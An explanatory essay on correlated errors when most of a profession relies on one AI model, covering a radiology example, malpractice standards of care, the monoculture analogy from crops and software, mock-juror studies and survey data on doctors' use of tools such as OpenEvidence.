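# Correlated errors when a whole profession relies on the same AI model

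## Shared errors and how professions set their standard of care

Correlated errors are mistakes that several people make when judging the same cases. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have always made some of them, because members of a profession learn from the same textbooks and teachers. These errors could become much more common if most of a profession takes advice from one artificial intelligence (AI) model. A flaw in that model can turn up in nearly everyone's work at once, and the colleague who might have caught the mistake is likely to make it too.

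In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a chest scan using a model that marks suspicious spots. The patient has a small tumour lying against a rib. The model, which handles most tumours well, misreads this kind as bone and marks nothing. The radiologist, who has seen the model be right all morning, reports the scan as clear. Doctors also make such mistakes without AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that about 5 percent of American outpatients, some 12 million adults a year, are given a wrong diagnosis or have a diagnosis missed.

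Suppose ten thousand radiologists, each working alone, miss 5 tumours in 100 for unrelated reasons such as a late shift or a gap in training. If they all follow the same model, each misses only 3 in 100 and the average patient is better off, but they all miss the same 3, which are always tumours against ribs. Without the model, two radiologists would both miss the same tumour about once in 400 times (5 percent of 5 percent). With it, they both miss 3 in 100, which is twelve times as often. A second reader who follows the model therefore catches none of the tumours the first one missed, when an unaided second reader would have caught nearly all of them. The real difference would be smaller, because a faint tumour is hard for every human reader and unaided errors are never wholly unrelated.

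How often judges err is a separate question from whether they err on the same cases. Statisticians measure the overlap as error correlation, written ρ, which here runs from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. In the strict sense, two judges share an error only when they give the same wrong answer. If one radiologist mistakes a tumour for bone and another mistakes it for an old infection, both are wrong, but their reports conflict, which is a reason to look again.

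If ten thousand radiologists follow one model that misses a rib tumour, their agreement looks like good evidence that the scan is clear. Only the progress of the disease can then reveal the error. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau point out in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that doctors may learn of a tumour the machine missed only several years later, or never, if it grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first.

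### Negligence and the custom of the profession

A patient harmed because a radiologist missed a tumour can sue for negligence, roughly, injuring someone by taking less care than the law requires. To win, the patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, which is the level of skill and care a professional must meet to avoid liability, and that this lapse caused the injury. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who sets that standard.

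For most trades, courts set the standard of care. They treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not decide the case. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about a tugboat that sailed the Atlantic coast without a working radio and so missed the storm warnings. Coastal carriers did not customarily carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the omission negligent, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

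Courts were more lenient with doctors. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) recounts that legal scholars agreed through the twentieth century that custom set the standard in medicine, so the law required doctors to do what competent members of the profession ordinarily did. Courts justified this mainly on the grounds that lay jurors were not qualified to call a widespread medical practice careless, and that doctors, unlike manufacturers, would put their patients ahead of their own income. Peters quotes a 2017 Wisconsin case for the view that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Courts have generally applied a similar rule to lawyers and other professionals.

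A custom-based standard measures each practitioner against the others, so it can identify a radiologist who misses what her colleagues catch, but not a tumour that they all miss. If ordinary competent practice is to follow the model, a radiologist who followed it has met the standard, and the patient's claim fails. A radiologist who overrode the model and was wrong has a harder case to argue. The pressure to conform predates AI. University physicians have told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited methods than to leave it.

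Courts sometimes find a whole profession at fault. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held that ophthalmologists should have given a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the specialty's standard did not call for it. Critics attacked the decision, and Froomkin and colleagues note that no other court followed it directly. But the law more broadly has also moved away from deferring to professional custom. According to Peters, nearly half the American states have formally abandoned the custom-based standard, and many others ignore it in practice, letting expert witnesses say what was acceptable without reference to what is usual.

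In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts consult, redefined reasonable medical care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent. Under this definition, a jury may find that customary practice falls short. The abstract of *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns that many courts will, for now, continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice. The new definition gives custom less weight but still depends on what clinicians consider competent. If they all consult the same model, their opinion may contain the model's mistake.

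### Deference, monoculture and base models

Deference means adopting a model's answer in place of one's own judgment, by choice or under pressure. It can be reasonable. For example, a radiologist who knows she misses 5 tumours in 100 and the model misses 3 has a decent reason to go with the model whenever the two disagree and she can't tell why. Automation bias is the less defensible tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* describes it as relying automatically, or too heavily, on a system's output, and requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of it. Human oversight here means that people review a system's outputs and have both the ability and the authority to reject them.

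Training and better screen design might reduce automation bias, but reasoned deference will persist as long as the model is more accurate on average. In the rib tumour case, though, both lead to the same report. Modern systems also encourage deference more than older instruments did. *Augmentation or erosion* observes that a laboratory analyser gives the doctor data to interpret, while an AI system typically supplies the interpretation.

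When enough practitioners defer to one model, the field becomes a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use the term only for fields where a single algorithm makes every decision of a given type. Professions will seldom be that uniform, so a looser definition suits them better, in which members of a field make most decisions with the same model or closely similar ones. The opposite is a polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different models or their own judgment.

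Brand names don't reliably show whether a profession relies on one model or several. Many professional AI products are adaptations of a general model built by another company, known as the base model (or "foundation model"). A hospital and the clinic across the road may buy from different vendors and still depend on the same base model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that products with common components tend to fail the same people, to earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues. How far the hypothesis holds for any set of products has to be measured.

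### From cornfields to diagnosis

The word monoculture comes from farming, and the best-known agricultural case involved a shared gene that closely resembles a shared base model. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) reports that in 1969, hybrids from just six breeding lines covered about 71 percent of American corn land. Breeders had also come to rely on a gene that left corn plants without viable pollen, which made hybrid seed simpler to produce. The same gene unintentionally made the plants more susceptible to one race of a leaf fungus. In favorable weather, the fungus spread over millions of acres and across many varieties of corn. Planting two varieties as a precaution did not protect a farmer if both carried the gene.

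The southern corn leaf blight epidemic of 1970 destroyed about 16 percent of the US corn crop. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the blight lasted a single year and was caused by an unlucky side effect of a useful advance. On those grounds, it disputes the common textbook account that the industry blundered by ignoring the dangers of uniformity.

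Computer scientists borrowed the comparison to describe how one attack can work on most machines when they all run the same software. *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture* (Birman and Schneider) reports on a workshop about the problem, and *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) argues from ecology that the richest systems are the most diverse. Writers on finance then applied the comparison to credit scoring, where lenders' converging methods had failed together when the economy worsened. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) traces this history and shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when no blight or crash occurs.

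Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, two law professors and a computer scientist, coined "diagnostic monoculture" for a situation in which the medical and legal systems standardise on one mechanised approach to diagnosis within a sub-specialty. They feared that malpractice law would help bring this about by eventually requiring doctors to use any system that outperformed them. They were more worried about how later systems would learn. If a set of symptoms regularly produces the wrong machine diagnosis and doctors act on it, those patients' records go into the database from which engineers train the next system. When every patient with those symptoms has received the same diagnosis and treatment, the database holds no cases that would point to a better one. Froomkin and colleagues argue that neither the system nor an outside observer would necessarily be able to detect that its results were worse than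 they could be, though they do not claim that such a system must get worse.

Hedden and Raghavan warn against condemning shared algorithms because of a quick analogy with crops, and agricultural science supports them. The National Research Council states that uniformity does not by itself make a crop vulnerable, since identical plants that all resist a fungus are safe from it. Diversity does not guarantee safety either. The American chestnut was genetically varied, but a single fungus nearly destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility. Similarly, professionals who think independently can all make the same error if they learned from the same mistaken textbook. The crop analogy also makes AI errors seem easier to detect than they are, because a farmer can see blighted corn from the road, while a scan misread as clear looks like any other clear scan.

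### A chain of four claims

The fear that one model could lead a whole profession into undetected error rests on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Malpractice law and the market push practitioners toward the same model, or toward closely similar ones.
2. Practitioners defer to the model, including on cases where it is wrong.
3. Their errors therefore fall on the same cases.
4. Because the errors coincide, colleagues, courts and the builders of later models have trouble seeing them.

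Any step from a shared model error to a shared standard of care may fail. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes a doctrine that could limit convergence by protecting doctors who follow the practice of a "respectable minority", even an old-fashioned one. Its chapter on liability says the law is relatively unlikely, for the foreseeable future, to make doctors defer so much that they lose their skills, though it also expects AI use to become part of the standard of care in time. Deference is not certain either, since a radiologist who studies the scan before looking at the model's marks may well see the tumour and trust her own judgment.

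Practitioners' errors can coincide to different degrees. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every institution uses the same model and errors become perfectly correlated. That would require everyone to accept the output unaltered. Errors will be less than perfectly correlated if practitioners sometimes overrule the model or use products with different weaknesses.

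Concealment is the most contested of the four. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture may make some faults easier to find, since outcomes trace back to one algorithm instead of many. The same miss repeated ten thousand times forms a pattern, unlike ten thousand unrelated lapses by individuals. But their main example is hiring, where an auditor can inspect the algorithm's ranking immediately. In cancer screening, somebody has to compare old reports with what later happened to the patients. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that enough experts would remain to do this, and observe that doctors can at least criticise one another.

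Opposing lawyers look for errors in each other's work, which gives litigation a check that medicine lacks. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises the possibility that a standard model would overlook extenuating circumstances or an emerging trend in the law. Opposing counsel has a strong incentive to point out such an omission, but may miss it too after consulting the same model.

The harm avoided also depends on which link fails. Without convergence, a profession still makes the scattered mistakes it has always made. If only concealment fails, ten thousand radiologists still miss tumours that lie against a rib, but someone finds out, and one correction to the model can then fix all their readings at once.

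## Legal evidence: how malpractice rules can steer a profession to the same model

Malpractice law can contribute to shared error in two ways. It may push doctors to use AI and make them wary of disagreeing with it, and it may treat their mistake as competent care if the AI misleads all of them on the same kind of case. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that experts see few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability. The evidence therefore consists mostly of legal argument, older cases about other technologies, and experiments with mock jurors.

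### From local custom to a national standard

Peters recounts that doctors were subject to the same negligence rule as everyone else at the start of the twentieth century. As the profession's social status rose, he writes, courts began deferring to medical custom, which let doctors set their own legal standard. Some courts still defer. In 2018, for example, Nebraska's Supreme Court defined the standard of care by "customary practices". The Supreme Court of Wyoming gave the simplest reason against deference in 1981, when it held that doctors cannot excuse negligence merely by showing that other doctors are negligent in the same way.

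The American Law Institute's 2024 Restatement follows the same reasoning. Peters quotes a draft comment on it, under which, if a profession's usual practice falls below its own idea of competence, it "should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." States may adopt the new standard to different degrees and at different times, according to Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025).

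Courts have also changed whom they compare a doctor with. They once used doctors in the same or a similar community, partly because they thought it unfair to expect a country practitioner to keep up with a city teaching hospital. Froomkin and colleagues report that courts now hold specialists to a more or less uniform national standard. They also cite research finding that when states moved from custom to a national standard of reasonableness, doctors' rate of adopting innovations converged on the national average. That research concerned older innovations, but it is direct evidence that changing the legal standard can make medical practice more alike from place to place.

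### How a better machine becomes a required one

Froomkin and colleagues begin their legal argument by assuming that a machine will one day beat specialists at some diagnostic task by a statistically significant margin. In the simplest version, the machine either misses fewer diseases or raises fewer false alarms, and does no worse on the other measure.

In states that ask what a reasonable doctor would do, a hospital that relied on unaided human diagnosis would then have to justify choosing the method with more errors. Only a very high price for the machine would excuse that choice, and Froomkin and colleagues doubt that the price will be high. An MRI scanner can cost up to $3 million and must be installed on site, whereas diagnostic software can run anywhere a hospital can send a scan. In states that still follow custom, the law would slow adoption at first, because the earliest users would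 be departing from usual practice. Once most of a specialty used the machine, the same rule would push the rest to adopt it. Froomkin and colleagues expect insurers and hospitals to require the machine fairly soon, since each would fear paying for a mistake that the machine might have prevented.

The law has changed this quickly before. In 1910 a Washington court declined to hold that failing to take an X-ray was negligence as a matter of law, because witnesses had testified that doctors used X-rays only as an extreme precaution. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough, on its face, to establish negligence. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use.

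Electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, is a less encouraging precedent. Early studies suggested that it would halve the rates of death during labour, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts based on the monitor continued, and by one estimate it is used in about 85 percent of American births. Some doctors blame the courts for adopting the technology too early and then sticking with it. If they are right, legal pressure can keep a whole specialty using one device even after the evidence for it has publicly weakened, and a flaw that nobody has noticed would presumably last longer.

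The law can require doctors to use a machine without requiring them to follow it. While a doctor and a machine together do better than either alone, the law should ordinarily require both. Once the machine alone does as well as the pair, the doctor's corrections do no good on average, and Froomkin and colleagues argue that a physician who overrides the machine then takes "a terrible malpractice risk". They accept that a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in, and that a doctor who acts on a ludicrous diagnosis would still be negligent. But the shared errors at issue here are plausible ones, and most radiologists would see nothing ludicrous in a model marking a scan clear.

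Their preferred remedy is for the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor. This would cost more because hospitals would still pay for both the physician and the machine.

### When every peer makes the same mistake

Suppose that nearly all radiologists now use the model that reads rib tumours as bone, and a patient sues after it misses her tumour. Her lawyer needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have reported the tumour. The defence experts reply that competent radiologists use this model, that it misses fewer tumours than an unaided reader does, and that their colleagues have cleared scans like hers. That answer is nearly decisive under a custom-based standard and still strong under the Restatement, because the colleagues whose practice helps set the standard make the same error.

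Froomkin and colleagues likewise expect doctors' exposure to malpractice claims to shrink once machine diagnosis is the standard of care.

Each of these verdicts may well be fair, since the radiologist used the more accurate method and negligence law has never compensated every bad outcome. The harm comes when such verdicts accumulate. A successful claim costs money, which gives a hospital and its insurer a reason to find out what went wrong. But if ten thousand radiologists miss the same kind of tumour and all of them have met the standard of care, few patients will win and few lawyers will take the next case. Lawsuits then stop alerting hospitals and insurers to the fault, even though many patients may have been injured. This last step is deduced from the doctrine rather than from a count of actual lawsuits.

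Medicine has produced errors of this kind without computers. Peters describes how oncologists were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades, while surgeons performed what he calls a worthless procedure on thousands of women. Throughout that time, a surgeon who performed it could cite professional custom in his defense.

Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that under English law, a defendant is not liable for a risk that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Some AI errors may become visible only after the system has handled a great many patients. A hospital sued over one of the first cases could therefore argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of misdiagnosis. If someone has collected data from the wider population showing repeated failures of the same sort, the patient can use it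 to argue that her injury was part of a pattern.

### Custom, dissent and product claims as safeguards

Courts can reject a whole profession's practice, as they did in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling v. Carey*, the tugboat and glaucoma cases. But both courts could name an existing precaution that the defendants had not taken. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand relied on the fact that some coastal carriers already had radios. He reasoned that where some had thought the device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

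A court judging a shared model error would need a similar point of comparison, such as a rival model that recognises rib tumours or a group of radiologists who read every scan before seeing the machine's marks. The patient's lawyer could probably find one if the profession used several models, but there may be none if everyone relies on the same model, so the power to overrule custom is weakest when it is most needed. Imaging is a partial exception because the scan survives. An expert who knows where the cancer later grew can show the jury a shadow on the original scan, although the defence will call that hindsight. A bad choice between two treatments seldom leaves such clear evidence.

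The respectable-minority rule could help by keeping some dissenters in practice. But Froomkin and colleagues limit it to approaches whose merits experts still dispute, and think it would not generally cover doctors who refuse to adopt a demonstrably better technique. If so, the protection weakens as evidence builds that the model is better on average, even if the dissenters are still better on the cases the model gets wrong. The rule is also only a defence for doctors, so it does not directly help a patient whom the majority has misdiagnosed.

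English doctors have broader protection. Under *Bolam*, a 1957 case about injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added, or in the judges' view made explicit, that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz observes that courts have used this requirement to question doctors who failed to use available diagnostic technology. The requirement would be harder to use against doctors who relied on a validated model, since it is logical to follow the more accurate method.

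In a product liability claim, the patient sues the company that supplied the model, so the case does not depend on what doctors consider competent. A single judgment against the company could lead it to correct every copy. This looks like the best remedy for a shared error, but it faces obstacles. Froomkin and colleagues point out that courts would first have to decide whether the AI is a good or a service, and then whether a faulty answer is a defect in that particular product or in its design. The distinction affects whether the patient must prove more than the defect itself. A supplier can also argue that an unexpected answer is not a defect, because people use machine learning to get beyond what its programmers put in.

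Proof may be the greater obstacle. Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed in its duty to keep records. She relies on an English case in which the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had not carried out mandatory noise assessments. The EU AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but a missed tumour may take years to become apparent. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the required period would no longer have them.

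### What mock jurors hold against radiologists

Doctors respond to what they expect a jury to do, and researchers have begun to test what jurors would do. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one over a radiologist who missed a lung cancer in a patient who later died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The control version did not involve AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made errors.

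In the brain bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. When the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent did, compared with 50 percent when both had missed it. In the lung cancer case, too, more participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer (78.7 percent) than when it had missed it. Bernstein calls the difference an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think of AI as something magical that gets everything right.

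Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against a radiologist whom the AI had contradicted once they had seen data on the AI's error rate. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the brain bleed, support for the patient also fell, from one half to one third, among participants who learned the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it clears that do contain the abnormality).

For correlated errors, the studies' result for agreement with the AI is at least as important as the penalty for disagreeing, which is what drew attention to them. The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in every version, but the mistake was easier to defend when the AI had also missed the bleed. In that case, between a third and a half of jurors sided with the patient, compared with nearly three quarters when the radiologist had ignored a correct warning.

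The penalty is also one-sided, falling on radiologists who dismiss something the AI has found. A radiologist who sees a shadow the model has ignored and orders another scan runs little risk of a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, the error most likely to lead to a malpractice claim in radiology. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, where doctors order unnecessary follow-up tests whenever the AI flags something. In the rib tumour case, a radiologist could therefore report the tumour without fearing a jury, but she would have less reason to look for it, because she has a fairly good defence if she and the model both miss it.

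*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study from 2026, tested whether a radiologist's working method affects how much they are blamed for an error. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist wrongly reported that there was none. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, and the bleeding got worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State reports that nearly 75 percent of participants found a failure of care after the single reading, compared with 53 percent after the double reading.

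This is encouraging because the method jurors preferred makes radiologists form an opinion before the AI can influence it. The law might therefore reward a habit that keeps errors independent. But the AI was right in both versions, so the study does not show whether jurors would give the same credit for a double reading if the AI had also missed the bleed. Most jurors still blamed the radiologist who read the scan twice, and hospitals may not allow time for this on every scan.

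### Unusual advice and ordinary care

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI treatment advice that departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German laypeople and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts have no lay jury and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

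Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's usual AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table regroups their average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

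| Treatment given | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating of either dose by 0.42 points, slightly more than the 0.29 points that giving the standard dose added regardless of the AI's advice. German physicians gave the AI's advice the most weight when it supported the unusual dose, which they rated 0.76 points higher with that support than without it. That figure is less certain than the American ones because the analysis included only 248 German physicians, all recruited through four academic hospitals.

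These results count against a general rule that doctors must obey AI. All the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, and Tacconelli and colleagues found that rejecting nonstandard advice was about as acceptable as following it. A doctor who overrules the AI in favour of ordinary treatment can point to normal practice in defence, but only while ordinary treatment differs from what the AI recommends. If the AI's advice becomes the standard of care, every doctor who rejects it departs from both the AI and normal practice. That combination is the bottom row of the table, which has the lowest rating in all three groups.

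These experiments share limits. Participants read short summaries without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors, and most real claims settle before trial. The results can still affect practice. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the double-reading study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such information is vital to anyone deciding whether to buy an AI product, impose a workflow on doctors or settle a case.

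### Who decides that a model is good enough

Berz argues that doctors don't have a duty to follow a machine just because it performs better on average. A model that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor in the case, and a model with a good overall score may still do poorly for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. An individual clinician can't easily check either. On her account, a duty to rely on AI arises only if the tool has regulatory approval, a recognised body has endorsed it, and doctors can get enough information about its limits and the reasons for a particular output. In England, that body might be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose guidelines courts already treat as evidence of responsible practice.

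Berz's conditions would delay the outcome that Froomkin and colleagues predict, and might prevent it for models that nobody can interpret, but they would not rule it out altogether. Berz accepts that once the conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the model's advice should have to explain why. She also accepts that as use of a tool becomes established, "formal endorsement may give way to professional custom". The ordinary *Bolam* test would then apply, with the difficulties that follow when everyone has the same custom.

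Endorsement could also either increase or reduce monoculture. A national body that tests a model on many kinds of patients is better placed than any single hospital to find the model's blind spots. But if it recommends only one product, it directs a whole country's doctors to that product at once and gives them a good legal reason to stay with it. The effect would depend largely on whether the body approved several tools and kept testing them afterward.

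In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Doctors have some cause for complaint, since Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

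The shield's effect on shared errors would depend on how legislators drafted it. Making developers pay for harm caused by their faulty models would restore the signal that malpractice suits lose when every doctor has met the standard of care, and would send it to the company able to fix the fault. But a law that protected doctors only when they followed the AI would widen the gap between the legal risks of agreeing and disagreeing with it, because a radiologist who trusted her own reading over the model's would have no protection.

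### Lawyers and other professions

Custom still carries more legal weight outside medicine, at least formally. Peters quotes the American Law Institute's 2000 Restatement on lawyers, which uses normal professional practice to define the ordinary standard of care, not only as evidence of what is reasonable. According to the same passage, this is generally true of all professions.

If most lawyers relied on one research model and it regularly overlooked a line of cases, a client would therefore face much the same problem as the patient with the rib tumour, but without the help of medicine's newer definition. Lawyers have opponents who benefit from finding their mistakes, but that check works less well when drafting a will or a contract, where nobody may look for an error until years later.

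### A duty to use AI, but not a particular AI

These doctrines don't require a particular vendor's product. If radiologists must use a demonstrably superior system, any system that meets that standard will do, so two hospitals could both comply while using products that fail on different patients. Malpractice law by itself pushes a profession toward AI, but whether it also pushes the profession toward one model depends on how many adequate models are on the market and on what insurers and endorsing bodies will accept. Froomkin and colleagues concede that cost alone could produce a very similar result.

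The legal argument could also narrow the choice between models. If a hospital must justify keeping human readers when a machine makes fewer errors, a patient's lawyer can also ask it to justify using the second-best machine. This argument would be weak if the two models score about the same or the better one costs far more. But if one model is clearly better at a similar price, it is the legally safest purchase for every hospital, even though patients as a group might be safer if some hospitals bought a different one.

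## Survey and market evidence: how many practitioners use the same few systems

Malpractice law can push a profession toward AI without requiring a particular product, so only surveys and sales figures can show how far practitioners have converged on the same systems. The answer depends on what counts as sharing a system. Two radiologists who use the same product clearly share one, but different products can also have the same fault if they share a base model. Even separately built models may share a fault if their makers trained them on the same collection of scans, or if the tools look up answers in the same guidelines.

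Settings also affect which errors hospitals share. Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can be set to raise an alarm when a patient's risk reaches 5 percent or only when it reaches 20 percent. Hospitals that all keep the manufacturer's default will miss the same kinds of borderline patients.

Most available figures count products or vendors. They seldom show which base model each product uses, so they can understate how many practitioners share the same one. They can also overstate the effect of sharing, because a doctor who has a tool may rarely open it or may disagree with its answer.

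### How many doctors use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72 percent of American respondents had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. The association's headline figure is 81 percent because it also counts doctors who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2026 questionnaire listed 17 applications instead of 15, which may account for a little of the rise.

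Doctors use much of this AI for paperwork, such as drafting notes and coding bills. Only 17 percent used it to assist with diagnosis. The most common use, at 39 percent, was summarising medical research and standards of care. This use also grew the most, from 13 percent in 2024, and a shared error could reach patients through it because a fault in a research summary can change what a doctor prescribes.

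Estimates of daily AI use among doctors vary widely. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, surveyed 3,151 American physicians and found that 37 percent used AI at least daily, according to Barchart's *Doximity study finds physicians rapidly adopting AI but accuracy concerns persist*. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52 percent of doctors use generative AI, the kind that composes text, daily. Offcall, which gives doctors information about pay, put daily use of AI tools in general at 67 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach*.

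Timing explains some of the gap, because Doximity pooled answers from spring 2025 with answers from the following winter, and the share using AI at all rose from 47 to 63 percent between the two. Recruitment may explain more, since people who like AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) cautions that Doximity's respondents may not represent doctors in general. None of these percentages measures how many doctors use the same systems, since doctors who all use AI every day could be using dozens of different ones.

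### A free chatbot for American doctors

The strongest sign of convergence on one product is doctors' use of OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. About 65 percent of American doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to company figures in NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. The core product is free for doctors because drug and device companies advertise on it. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) cites an estimate by Anupam Jena, a doctor studying 90 million of the queries, that about 60 percent of searches concern clinical decisions, where the doctor describes a patient and asks what to do.

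OpenEvidence has counted its users in several ways. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites a report from seven months earlier that half of American doctors had signed up, but a doctor can sign up and never return. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* gives the company's estimate of daily use as 40 percent of doctors, while MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* gives it as a majority.

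The April figures suggest fairly light use. If the United States has roughly a million practising doctors and 65 percent of them account for 27 million encounters, those doctors consulted the chatbot an average of about 40 times each that month, or about twice per working day. Other licensed clinicians can use it too, so the doctors' average is probably lower.

Independent surveys are small but show the same pattern. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed clinicians who treat inpatients at one large American teaching hospital. Of the 54 who replied, 18 used no AI, 28 mainly used OpenEvidence and 4 mainly used ChatGPT. The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any of these products. Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, reports that executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned from OpenEvidence that a third of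 their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly.

Neither hospital had required its staff to use the chatbot, so a profession can evidently converge a good deal without being legally required to. Word of mouth may help. In a survey of doctors in training at the University at Buffalo, 36 of the 39 who answered said they learned about new resources from other residents (Aronoff and Mueller, 2026, *Resident resource use in clinical settings*).

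Most doctors in the Buffalo survey used more than one source. Of the 39 respondents, 23 frequently used OpenEvidence and 35 frequently used UpToDate, an established clinical reference. They named 3.5 resources each on average, and the four who named only one all named UpToDate. The respondents were under 9 percent of the residents invited, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

Webull's *Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined*, a company press release, describes a randomised study in which one group of doctors could work through real clinical cases with any tool they liked. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3 percent of their responses, all other outside AI in 19.8 percent, and no outside AI in more than half. For correlated errors, the last figure matters more than OpenEvidence's lead over its rivals, which the company presents as a victory.

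OpenEvidence is not necessarily the most common product elsewhere. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that 83 percent of physicians used ChatGPT in a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in the United States, Canada, China and four European countries. This may differ from the hospital survey's result partly because Bagla and colleagues asked only which platform each person used most.

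Doctors who avoid OpenEvidence may still rely on the same literature. A product review titled *OpenEvidence* lists licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and Cochrane, among others, and puts the number of UpToDate users at more than 3 million worldwide. Both products may repeat an error in a guideline, as textbooks have long done. But if OpenEvidence misstates a correct guideline, a colleague who checks UpToDate may notice the error.

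DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* describes templates that let users change how the chatbot responds, and a marketplace where clinicians share them. Templates could make the chatbot's answers to doctors more varied, or more uniform if everyone downloads the same popular one.

### What hospitals buy

A hospital's choice of AI tools can affect everyone who works there, including doctors who would never choose a chatbot for themselves. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals. Of these, 77 percent used generative AI and 69 percent used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis. The share of hospitals using generative AI built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, rose from about 32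 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025.

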